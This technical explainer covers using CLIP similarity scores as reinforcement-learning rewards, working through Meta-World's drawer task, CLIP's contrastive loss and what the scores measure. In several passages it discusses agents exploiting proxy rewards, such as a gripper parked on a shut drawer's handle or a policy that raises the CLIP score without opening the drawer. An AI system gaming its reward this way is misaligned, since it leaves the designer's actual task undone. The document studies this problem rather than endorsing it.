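# CLIP similarity scores as rewards: how they are trained and whether they track task success

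## Rewards, and why one would take them from an image-text model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to supply the reward, which is easy for a board game because the rules determine who won. A kitchen robot has no such rules, so engineers have usually either written a formula for the reward or asked people to judge what the robot did.

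Since about 2022, researchers have also tried getting rewards from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021 and that together measure how well a picture fits a sentence. The designer describes the task in one sentence, a camera photographs the scene, and the reward is how well the photograph fits the sentence. This method takes little effort to set up and can be applied to many tasks, but it works only if the fit improves as the robot gets closer to completing the task. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

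### An arm and a drawer

One example is a robot arm that has to open a drawer. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) includes this task in its benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a Sawyer robot arm, so published numbers are available for it.

The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the gripper and drawer are and how everything is moving. Meta-World condenses it into 39 numbers, including the gripper's position, how far its fingers are open, the drawer handle's position and the handle's target position. Outside a simulator, a robot seldom has such numbers. Instead it has a camera image, which shows only part of the state (the arm may well be blocking the handle). Whatever the agent gets to see is called an observation.

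An action in Meta-World is four numbers, three for how far the gripper should move in each direction and one for the force on its fingers. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, nowadays almost always a neural network that takes in the state or the image and puts out an action. The arm gets 500 steps per attempt, or episode, and each step yields a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

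$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Yu and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. An arm that opens the drawer early and keeps it open therefore receives more reward than one that opens it later.

In this procedure, only the rewards specify that the drawer should be open. The simplest choice is a reward of 1 when the handle is where it should be and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only on success. It is unambiguous but very hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the gripper more or less at random, and 500 random movements will hardly ever hook a handle and pull it. Almost every episode therefore ends with a return of zero, and a policy that nearly reached the handle scores the same as one that went nowhere near it. A dense reward is appealing because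 the agent receives it at every step, and ideally it grows as the arm makes progress.

### Writing the reward by hand

The dense reward that Yu and colleagues give for opening the drawer has two parts:

$$R = 5\,\big[\,L(\text{handle to target}) + L(\text{gripper to handle})\,\big]$$

Each $L$ equals 1 when its distance is close to zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The maximum reward is 10 per step, which the arm receives when it holds the handle of a fully open drawer.

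The history of the Meta-World benchmark suggests that reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) recounts that the designers first wrote one reward function, for picking up an object and placing it somewhere else, and adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, no policy trained on the adapted reward had a high success rate, however well it maximised that reward. The second version used 50 mostly separate functions. Where training on a task still fell short, the designers could add further geometric constraints to its function until PPO, a standard algorithm, learned the task. With these functions, PPO reaches a success rate of roughly 90% within 20 million steps on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This took specialists two attempts, even though they could read the exact position of every object from the simulator.

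A reward for a robot on wheels needs more terms. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), the reward for opening a drawer has ten. The robot gains reward for bringing its hand to the handle, grasping it, pulling, letting go once the drawer is open and returning the hand to its resting position, with a bonus for success. It loses reward for leaving a two-by-three-metre area in front of the drawer and for moving its base. Someone had to choose the weight of each term, and very little of that work carries over to a task such as wiping a table.

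Having people rate the robot's behaviour at every step would be impractical, since 20 million steps at one second per judgement would take a rater 231 days of continuous work. The usual alternative is to collect judgements on a sample of behaviour and train a second network, a reward model, to predict them. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) still describes this as typically expensive, because the reward model needs a large amount of feedback. The paper also describes reward formulas as often infeasible for the real tasks it is concerned with.

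### What the designer wants and what the formula pays for

The intended reward, a proxy reward and task success are easy to confuse. The intended reward would express exactly what the designer wants. For the drawer, that means open, but presumably also undamaged, with its contents still inside and the cup on top of the cabinet still standing. Nobody writes down all of these requirements. A proxy reward is one that a computer can calculate in place of the intended reward, and both formulas above are proxies. Task success is whether the arm actually did the task, as judged from the simulator's state or by a person. In Meta-World, the arm succeeds at this task if the handle is within 3 cm of its target.

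If the gripper rests on the handle of the closed drawer and never opens it, the second part of the Meta-World formula stays at its maximum, and the arm receives at least 5 of the possible 10 points at every step. Over a 500-step episode, 5 points per step give a discounted return of about 497. That is higher than the return of a policy that fumbles for 100 steps with almost no reward, then opens the drawer and holds it open until the end at 10 points per step, which is about 359.

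This does not make it a bad reward. An arm that opens the drawer at once and holds it there can approach a return of 993, so an algorithm that searches well enough will learn to open drawers, and the success rates that McLean and colleagues give suggest that PPO mostly does. But the example shows that one cannot infer success from the return. Yu and colleagues note that reward values do not directly indicate how successful a policy is, so they evaluate every policy with a separate success test.

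The designer also chooses the success test. *Meta-World*'s 3 cm threshold could have been 2 or 5. *Chunking the Critic* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, counts an episode only if the success condition holds at the very last step, so an arm that opens the drawer and then knocks it shut has failed. The wheeled robot succeeds only if the drawer is open, it has let go of the handle, and its hand is within 15 cm of the resting position. The same open drawer can therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in another. Still, a success test is much closer to what the designer wants than a dense reward usually is, and most of the experiments with CLIP use one to evaluate their rewards.

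### CLIP and its scores

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image and its own text score higher than mismatched pairs. Both encoders produce lists of numbers of the same length, in one shared space, so any image can be compared with any sentence, even if the two were never paired in training. CLIP was first used for classification and retrieval. To sort photographs of animals, one scores each photograph against "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the sentence with the highest score. To search a collection, one scores every picture in it against the search phrase. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the best CLIP model got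 76.2% right. This matched ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, although CLIP used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Producing such labels takes a lot of labor. The full ImageNet project needed more than 25,000 workers, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *CLIP*. OpenAI also published the code and the trained weights, so other researchers could use the scores for their own purposes.

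The list of numbers into which an encoder turns an image or a text is its embedding. In the released models an embedding has between 512 and 1,024 numbers, but two are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose the text encoder turns "an open drawer" into (3, 4). The image encoder turns a photograph of the open drawer into (4, 3) and a photograph of the shut drawer into (10, 0). Each pair of numbers is an arrow from the origin of a sheet of graph paper, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

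$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lengths. For the open drawer this gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the shut drawer it gives (3×10 + 4×0) / (5×10) = 30/50 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Without dividing by the lengths, the shut drawer would have scored higher, 30 to 24, only because its arrow is longer. The cosine always lies between −1, for arrows in opposite directions, and 1, for arrows in the same direction. In practice one first scales every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

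The CLIP score of an image and a sentence is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and a CLIP reward is any reward computed from such scores. The numbers above are invented. With real embeddings, the scores for the open and shut drawers may be much closer together, or in the wrong order.

### One sentence in place of a formula

With CLIP, the drawer task needs a camera and the words "an open drawer". The agent's reward at each step is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current picture and the sentence. No one has to measure where the handle is, choose weights or label anything for this task, and switching to another task takes only a new sentence. *RoboCLIP* (2023), which compares a sentence with a video of the whole episode rather than a single picture, calls language "the most naturalistic way to define a task" and uses plain phrases such as "robot closing green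 drawer". Rocamonde and colleagues used the single-picture reward with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, a task for which their simulator had no reward.

Such a reward is also dense. Every image gets a score, so even a clumsy early policy receives a signal that varies with what it does. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning over long tasks, reports that this density significantly helps exploration, especially in open-ended settings such as the game Minecraft. The reward is also fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026), a recent method that still builds its reward from CLIP embeddings and a sentence describing the goal, reports about 5 milliseconds per frame, against about 2 seconds for methods in which a generative vision-language model first writes a caption. At those speeds,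 processing 20 million steps one frame at a time would take about 28 hours with CLIP and 463 days with captions.

A CLIP score is useful as a reward only if it tracks task success. A high score means that two embeddings point in similar directions, whereas success means that the handle is within 3 cm of a target position. Any connection between the two has to come from what the encoders learned from captioned images, and classification tests that only partially. Classification requires picking the best of several sentences for one image, whereas a reward has to correctly rank thousands of nearly identical images of the same arm and cabinet against one sentence. OpenAI gave an early reason for caution when it announced CLIP, reporting that the model was only slightly better than random guessing at judging how close the nearest car in a photo was. Judging how far a drawer is open also depends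 on distance.

Training adds a difficulty that classification does not have, because the agent's behaviour changes over millions of steps in whatever direction raises the CLIP score, whereas photographs on the internet were not taken to score well. If a gripper hovering in front of a shut drawer matches "an open drawer" better than an open drawer does, training will tend to produce a hovering gripper. In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of their own humanoid experiments, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) name robustness to this kind of pressure as the first major open question about the method. Does a high score mean that the robot did the task, and does it still mean that after an agent has trained to raise the score?

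## The training objective: matching captions to images within a batch

CLIP's training repeated one task on about 390,000 different batches of images and captions. In each batch, the two encoders were trained to match each image with its own caption. Any connection between a CLIP score and an open drawer comes from this training, and the encoders learned about drawers and the word "open" only as much as helped with the matching. The score's usefulness as a reward therefore depends a good deal on which wrong captions were in the same batch as an image's own caption.

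### Picking a caption instead of predicting its words

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first tried a harder task, training an image network together with a language model that predicted each image's caption word by word. The language model had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computation as the image network, but the system learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted which words were in the caption, regardless of order. They attribute this to the wide variety of text that accompanies pictures. A photo of an open drawer might be captioned "an open drawer", "finally sorted out the kitchen!" or the name of a furniture range, and no one could guess the exact words from the photo.

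CLIP's developers therefore switched to a proxy task they considered easier, matching each image to its whole text within a batch. They kept the crude text encoding and changed only the objective, which made the system a further four times more efficient at learning ImageNet's classes. Combined with the earlier threefold gain, this makes matching about twelve times as efficient as word-by-word prediction.

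Matching captions is easier than predicting their words, but a network trained this way can miss details that a reward depends on. It only has to detect enough in an image to rule out the other captions in the batch. If none of them mentions a drawer, the network can pick the right caption by detecting the drawer, whereas predicting the words "fully open" would require it to detect that the drawer is fully open. Testing on ImageNet was unlikely to reveal this problem, because ImageNet's thousand classes differ mainly in what object the picture shows.

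### From a batch to a loss

A batch contains $N$ images and their $N$ texts. OpenAI trained five ResNets, an older type of network, and three Vision Transformers as image encoders. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. In the largest one, ViT-L/14, the squares are 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into 256 squares. The text encoder is also a Transformer. It takes at most 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output at the end-of-text marker represents the whole text.

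The two encoders can produce vectors of different sizes. In ViT-L/14, the image encoder outputs 1,024 numbers and the text encoder outputs 768. A linear projection maps each output into a shared 768-dimensional space by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, so each number in the result is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Normalisation then scales both vectors to length 1, and their dot product is the CLIP score.

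Computing the cosine between every image and every text in a batch of $N$ pairs gives an $N$ by $N$ table, with a row for each image and a column for each text. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other cells hold mismatched pairs, called negatives. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the table has about 1.07 billion cells, all but 32,768 of them negatives.

Next comes the logit scale $s$, a single learned number that multiplies every cosine in the table. The softmax turns each row into probabilities. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine of image $i$ and text $j$, the predicted probability that text $j$ belongs to image $i$ is

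$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s\,c_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s\,c_{ik}}}$$

The cross-entropy of the row is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the true text. It is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and 10.4 if the model merely guesses among 32,768 texts. The same calculation down each column asks, for one text, which of the images it belongs to. CLIP's contrastive loss is the average over all rows and all columns:

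$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,c_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,c_{ji}}}\right]$$

Training adjusts both encoders, both projections and $s$ to reduce this loss. The column half of the loss resembles a reward because it compares many images against one sentence. But the images in a column come from all over the internet, whereas a robot's reward has to compare one frame with the next.

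Without the logit scale, the loss could never become small. Even an unattainably good table, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, would give a loss of 8.4 at $s = 1$, not much below the 10.4 from guessing. Radford and colleagues started the temperature, $1/s$, at 0.07, so $s$ began at about 14, and let training change it. They capped $s$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from several kinds of data, describes a result by Gui and colleagues that the best temperature converges to zero under idealised assumptions, which gives some theoretical reason to expect $s$ to keep growing.

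OpenAI trained both encoders from scratch on the 400 million pairs for 32 epochs, or passes through the data, for a total of 12.8 billion pairs seen in 390,625 batches. It altered the images only by taking a random square crop. Training ViT-L/14 took 12 days on 256 GPUs.

### Two batches of two captions

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a fully open drawer and only two captions, and the logit scale is at its cap of 100. (The cosines here are examples, not measurements.) The photo's own caption, "drawer fully open", has a cosine of 0.30, and "a dog on a beach" has 0.15. Scaling turns these into 30 and 15, and only the difference matters:

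$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15}} \approx 0.9999997$$

The loss for this photo is 0.0000003, so the model can learn almost nothing from the comparison. Even in a full batch, with 32,767 unrelated captions all at a similarity of 0.15, the true caption would still get a probability of 0.99, and the loss would be only 0.01.

Now replace the dog with "drawer nearly open", at 0.288, and let the photo's own caption have 0.290:

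$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

The loss is 0.60, hardly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope with respect to the gap between the two cosines has size $s(1-p)$. This is 45 for the two drawer captions and 0.00003 for the drawer and the dog, so the slope is about 1.5 million times as large for the near-identical caption. In a full batch with 32,766 unrelated captions at 0.15, the photo's loss would be 0.61, nearly all of it from the near-identical caption.

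The encoders are therefore trained directly to tell a fully open drawer from a nearly open one only when both appear in the same batch. They may also learn something about the difference indirectly, from doors, boxes and jars that people describe as open or half open, but those comparisons also have to occur within a batch.

The captions also have to mention the difference between the images. If two photos show a drawer at different positions and both are captioned "kitchen drawer", the row half of the loss cannot separate the identical captions, and the column half is lowest when both photos score the same for that caption. Having both photos in a batch therefore trains the encoders to ignore the drawer's position, at least for that caption. More generally, contrastive training treats the text of every other image as unrelated, an assumption that *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*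 (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls noisy and imperfect.

### How often near neighbours meet

If OpenAI shuffled the pairs at random before every epoch, as is usual, the chance that two given pairs shared a batch is easy to work out. Once the first pair has its place, 32,767 of the other 399,999,999 pairs join it:

$$\frac{32{,}767}{399{,}999{,}999} \approx 0.0000819$$

Over 32 epochs, the chance of at least one meeting is

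$$1 - (1 - 0.0000819)^{32} \approx 0.0026$$

or about 0.26%. A particular photo of a fully open drawer and a particular photo of a nearly open one most likely never met.

Similar photos share a batch more often when there are many of them. An image-caption pair with $k$ near neighbours will share a batch with them about $0.0026\,k$ times on average over the whole training, which is 0.26 times for 100 neighbours and 26 times for 10,000. Learning the distinction in general does not depend on which two drawers share a batch, so we can also count every time any two members of a group of $k$ similar pairs do. There are $k(k-1)/2$ ways to choose two members, so the expected total is about $0.0013\,k^2$. This is 13 for a group of 100, about 1,300 for a group of 1,000, and about 131,000 for a group of 10,000. A distinction that appears in ten times as many captions therefore comes up about a hundred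 times as often in training.

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training data by searching for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases from the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. If "drawer" was a query and reached that limit, an average batch held 1.6 of its pairs. Other queries, such as "kitchen", will have brought in more pictures of drawers. Still, most pictures of drawers on the internet probably show different pieces of furniture next to text about the wood or the price, and few captions state how far a drawer is open. Captions that differ from each other only in word order or in a "not" are probably rare as well.

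### The score that would make the loss as small as possible

One can also ask what the scores would be if training went perfectly, with unlimited data and encoders able to give any pair any score. Take an image $x$ and the texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ in its batch. One of them came with the image, so it appears with probability $p(y \mid x)$. The others came with unrelated images, so each appears with its general frequency $p(y)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text $j$ is the true one is

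$$P(j) = \frac{p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}{\sum_{k} p(y_k \mid x)/p(y_k)}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The softmax predicts $e^{g(x, y_j)} / \sum_k e^{g(x, y_k)}$, where $g = s\,c$ is the scaled score. The two agree if $g(x,y)$ is the logarithm of $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ plus an amount that is the same for every text, though it may depend on the image. Applied to the columns, the same argument allows an added amount that may depend on the text but not on the image. Both conditions hold only if the added amount is a plain constant. Since $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ equals $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, the ideal scaled score is

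$$g^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction is how many times more often the image and text occur together than they would by chance, and its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for CLIP's loss in the limit of very large batches.

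Suppose "an open drawer" is the caption of one in 100,000 web images, one in 100 images similar to a certain photo of an open drawer, and one in 1,000 images similar to a photo of the same drawer shut. The caption is then 1,000 times as common among images like the first photo as on the web overall, and 100 times as common among images like the second. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 6.9 and 4.6, so at a scale of 100, the two ideal cosines differ by 0.023. Whether the drawer is open affects the ideal score only through how often people write that caption next to similar pictures.

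Real scores fall short of this ideal, partly because cosines are bounded. A text that never occurs with an image has a pointwise mutual information of minus infinity, which no bounded score can reach. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) makes this point about contrastive learning in general, but adds that cosines work better in practice than unbounded dot products. It concludes that embeddings can be useful without reproducing pointwise mutual information. For CLIP the bound seems a minor problem, because at a scale of 100 the scaled scores can range from −100 to 100, and lowering the score of a clearly mismatched caption even further would hardly change the loss.

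The length of the embeddings is a tighter limit. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, every row in the table of cosines is a weighted sum of at most $d$ basic rows, and the constant adds one more. Wen and colleagues note that such embeddings cannot reproduce the ideal scores exactly if the ideal table needs more than $d+1$ basic rows. ViT-L/14 has 769 basic rows to describe hundreds of millions of images, so it has to approximate. Because the loss is an average over random batches, errors in comparisons that seldom come up presumably increase it the least.

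Uesaka and colleagues compare the texts "a photo of dogs" and "a photo of poodles". The first fits a wide range of pictures and the second fits part of that range, but CLIP represents each text by a single point, which can't show how wide its range is. They propose using a set of weighted points instead. They also calculate that if every scaled score is within $\Delta$ of its ideal value, the loss of a simple classifier built from the embeddings changes by at most $2\Delta$. When the scores are used as a reward, errors of this size can put two pictures in the wrong order whenever their ideal scores differ by less than $2\Delta$. Pictures of a dog and a drawer differ enough to be ranked correctly despite sizeable errors, but pictures of the same drawer in two positions may well not.

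Finite batches do not move the ideal, since the Bayes argument works for any $N$. They limit how much a low loss can prove. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the relation

$$I \geq \log N - \mathcal{L}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the image and text embeddings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For CLIP's batches $\log N$ is 10.4, or 15 bits. A perfect loss of zero would therefore guarantee 15 bits of shared information, which is just what it takes to pick one text out of 32,768. Those 15 bits can easily be about the type of object, the setting and the style of the photo, and leave out how far the drawer is open. Doubling the batch adds one bit to the guarantee.

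### A yes-or-no question for every cell

SigLIP, the model of Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the softmax with a separate decision for each cell of the table: do this image and this text belong together? Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_{ij}(s\,c_{ij} + b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a negative, and $b$ is a learned bias. Zhai and colleagues start with $s = 10$ and $b = -10$, so a pair with a cosine near zero gets a predicted chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being true. That is close to the actual share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768, which is 1 in 32,768. Without the bias, the first training steps would mostly correct for the large number of negatives.

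The sigmoid loss needs less memory than the softmax loss because the computer can work through the table in pieces. Four of Google's TPU-v4 chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax. The sigmoid loss also gives better results in batches below about 16,000, and the difference shrinks in larger ones. By the same reasoning as before, the ideal value of $s\,c_{ij} + b$ is the pointwise mutual information minus $\log(N-1)$. The sigmoid loss therefore fixes the constant that CLIP's loss leaves open, but the ideal order of the images for any one sentence stays the same.

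With the sigmoid loss, too, similar pairs have to appear in the same batch for the model to learn to tell them apart, because a negative with a low score adds almost nothing to the loss. Zhai and colleagues tested this by ignoring most of the 268 million negatives in a batch of 16,000 pairs, in the extreme case keeping only 1.6 for each true pair. Training failed when they kept the negatives with the lowest loss. Keeping a random selection worked but reduced accuracy, while keeping only the hardest negatives almost preserved it. This is good evidence that the arithmetic of the two small batches carries over to real training. However, the test measured ImageNet accuracy, and the hardest negative in a random batch is more likely to be another breed of dog than the same drawer two centimetres further in.

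Larger random batches bring similar pairs together more often, but they soon stop improving classification and retrieval. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs in a variant with a fixed image encoder, and found that the benefit levelled off at around 32,000. When they trained both encoders, the sigmoid loss did best at 32,000 and the softmax at 98,000, and both did worse at 307,000. A multilingual version also showed no clear improvement beyond 32,000. They had expected it to gain more, because a larger batch contains more captions in the same language and so more hard negatives. These classification and retrieval tests do not measure whether larger batches would keep helping the model tell the position of a drawer.

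### What later encoders changed

Three encoders from 2025 show how the training recipe has developed. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) comes from Google DeepMind, and the other two come largely from Meta. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP model trained on text in more than 300 languages, and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained for both images and video.

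| Encoder | Matching loss | Pairs in the data | Batch size | Pairs seen | Chance that two given pairs meet | Meetings of near neighbours (CLIP = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | softmax | 0.4 billion | 32,768 | 12.8 billion | 0.26% | 1 |
| SigLIP 2 | sigmoid | about 10 billion | 32,000 | 40 billion | 0.001% | 3 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | softmax | 5 billion | 75,366 | 29 billion | 0.009% | 5 |
| Perception Encoder | softmax | 5.4 billion | 131,000 | 86 billion | 0.04% | 27 |

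The last two columns follow from the others, again assuming random batches. Two given pairs meet less often than in CLIP's training because the datasets are so much larger. But a larger dataset also contains more near neighbours. If they make up the same share of every dataset, the total number of meetings grows with the number of pairs seen times the batch size, and by that count all three encoders get more practice at fine distinctions than CLIP did. (For MetaCLIP 2 the table uses the 5 billion pairs in the conference slides of Chuang and colleagues. The project page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), mentions 2.5 billion, which would quadruple the chance that two given pairs meet, to about 0.035%, but leave the last column unchanged.)

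MetaCLIP 2 keeps CLIP's loss and deliberately changes little of its design. Besides enlarging the batch, Chuang and colleagues changed the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the model size and, most importantly, how the data are selected. They limit how many pairs each concept contributes, as OpenAI did with its cap of 20,000, so that common concepts such as cats and cars do not dominate the data. An earlier English version with 2.5 billion pairs had a limit of 170,000, or 0.007% of the data, compared with 0.005% for OpenAI. Such a limit improves the coverage of rare concepts and reduces the share of the most common ones, which have the most near neighbours.

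SigLIP 2 adds other objectives to the sigmoid loss. One brings back the word prediction that OpenAI had dropped. A decoder uses the image encoder's output to predict the caption, the coordinates of a region that a phrase describes, and a description of the region at given coordinates. In the last fifth of training, two more objectives train the image encoder to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, one from partial views of a picture and the other with half of the picture's patches hidden. Tschannen and colleagues report that these additions improve the model's ability to locate things in a picture. They train the image encoder to keep information about position in a way that doesn't depend on which captions share a batch.

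Only the two smallest SigLIP 2 models were trained on selected batches. In a final stage of 4 billion examples, the small model and a larger teacher model together scored candidate pairs for "learnability", roughly how much the small model could still learn from them, and the best 32,000 out of 64,000 or more made up each batch. Of the changes in these three recipes, only this one deliberately alters which pairs share a batch. The candidates are still random web pairs, though, so images of one drawer in two positions can share a batch only if both are among the candidates.

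Bolya and colleagues attribute the benefit of large batches to hard negatives. Increasing the batch size from 32,000 to 64,000 pairs raised their model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and its average on a group of harder image tests by 1.1 points. The change also doubled the number of pairs seen in training, from 12 to 24 billion, so the result doesn't show that harder negatives alone caused the gain.

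Wen and colleagues add a penalty to the contrastive loss for information that the image embedding retains about the image beyond what the text conveys, and they report consistent gains over CLIP. This penalty could make the model worse as a reward, because the exact position of a drawer is the kind of detail that a photo contains and its caption leaves out.

Bolya and colleagues report what may be the most interesting result for robotics. They trained their largest image encoder with CLIP's loss and found that its middle layers held features that rivalled those of specialised models on spatial tasks such as tracking objects and estimating depth. The final output, which is the only part a CLIP score uses, did not provide these features in usable form without additional training. An encoder can thus represent where things are and still lose much of that information in its last layers, where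 the only requirement is to match a caption.

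## What a similarity score measures

CLIP's similarity scores are cosines, which can range from −1 to 1, but they occupy only a small part of that range. A score of 0.26 between a photo of a kitchen and the sentence "an open drawer" may therefore not be a weak match. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade image captions, found no negative scores in four collections of captioned images. One of its footnotes, which *Faster Diffusion* (2023) reproduces, gives the usual range as roughly zero to 0.4. The CLIPScore metric multiplies the scores by 2.5 to spread them out, a factor that suits only one of OpenAI's models, ViT-B/32.

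Correct captions tend to score around 0.3. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 0.305 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions that people wrote for them. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) finds that scores with the correct class name peak at about 0.25. But *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of captions that contain mistakes, also reports averages between 0.30 and 0.35. So 0.26 is typical of a correct label, low for a correct sentence, and lower still than the average for captions that are wrong in some detail. (The exact CLIP model may differ between these figures, so they are only a rough guide.)

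### Four things a good match can mean

A sentence can fit a picture in at least four senses: association, truth, completeness and progress. Association is how much more often people put the sentence next to such images than next to images in general. An ideally trained CLIP would measure this. Truth is whether the sentence correctly describes the image, and it can easily differ from association. The caption "a photograph" is true of any photo of a shut drawer, but people presumably write it about as often next to such photos as next to images in general, so the ratio of the two frequencies is about 1 and its logarithm about 0. The false caption "an open drawer" had a logarithm of 4.6 for the shut drawer in the earlier example, so at a scale of 100 it should score 0.046 higher than the true caption.

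In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested a similar conflict on real photographs. They took a short correct phrase about a COCO photo and added one plausible but false detail, for example changing "log" to "log and zebras" when there were no zebras. In 509 hand-checked comparisons, CLIP scored the correct phrase higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 27.8% when the false detail was a relation between two things. Length may explain part of this, since a bare noun looks less like a typical caption than a longer phrase does. Kargi and colleagues attribute the result to training on whole captions, which does little to train the encoders to match each part of a caption to the image. On either explanation, a false detail can raise the score if it makes the text more like a caption people would write for such a picture.

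Completeness is whether the sentence covers everything that matters. If a picture shows an open drawer and a cup that has fallen from the top of the cabinet and broken, "an open drawer" is true of the picture but leaves out the cup, so the designer cannot count on the broken cup to lower the score. Adding "and an unbroken cup" to the sentence would help only if the score responded correctly to the addition. Even after Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the separate parts of captions, it ranked a phrase with a correct addition above the short phrase, and one with a false addition below it, in only 58.2% of cases.

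Progress is how close the agent is to its goal, which can differ from how well a description fits the scene. When a gripper is hooked around the handle of a shut drawer, the description "an open drawer" is false, although success may be a second away. If the drawer is a third open but the arm has jammed against the cabinet, the description is closer to the truth and the goal may be much further off. A still image also can't show whether the arm is pulling the drawer open or pushing it shut.

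CLIP's training contained no information about what comes before or after a picture. Wen and colleagues describe a result about LIV, a model that learns from videos how close each frame is to a goal. If every video is cut to a single frame showing the goal, LIV's loss for learning progress becomes exactly CLIP's loss, so CLIP in effect learned from goal pictures alone.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots rewards from image-text models along a successful run of Meta-World's button-pressing task. The rewards often oscillated or dropped as the arm approached the button. One run doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a score need not rise with progress, even when the run succeeds.

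### Scores as odds

CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. If two captions of one image score 0.26 and 0.24, then at a scale of 100 the odds in favour of the higher-scoring caption are

$$e^{100\,(0.26-0.24)} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

to 1. Scores of 0.86 and 0.84 would give the same odds. As a raw reward, however, the gap is just 0.02. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the drawer task, an agent that received 0.26 at every step of a 500-step episode would have a return of 25.8, compared with 23.8 for an agent that received 0.24.

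The odds compare how likely each of the two captions is to have come with the image, assuming that exactly one of them did. Both captions may be true, or neither. The probabilities also depend on the other captions in the list, so a score of 0.26 does not correspond to a fixed probability. With only two captions, the one at 0.26 gets a probability of 88%. Adding a third caption at 0.28 cuts this to 12%, although the image and the first two captions have not changed.

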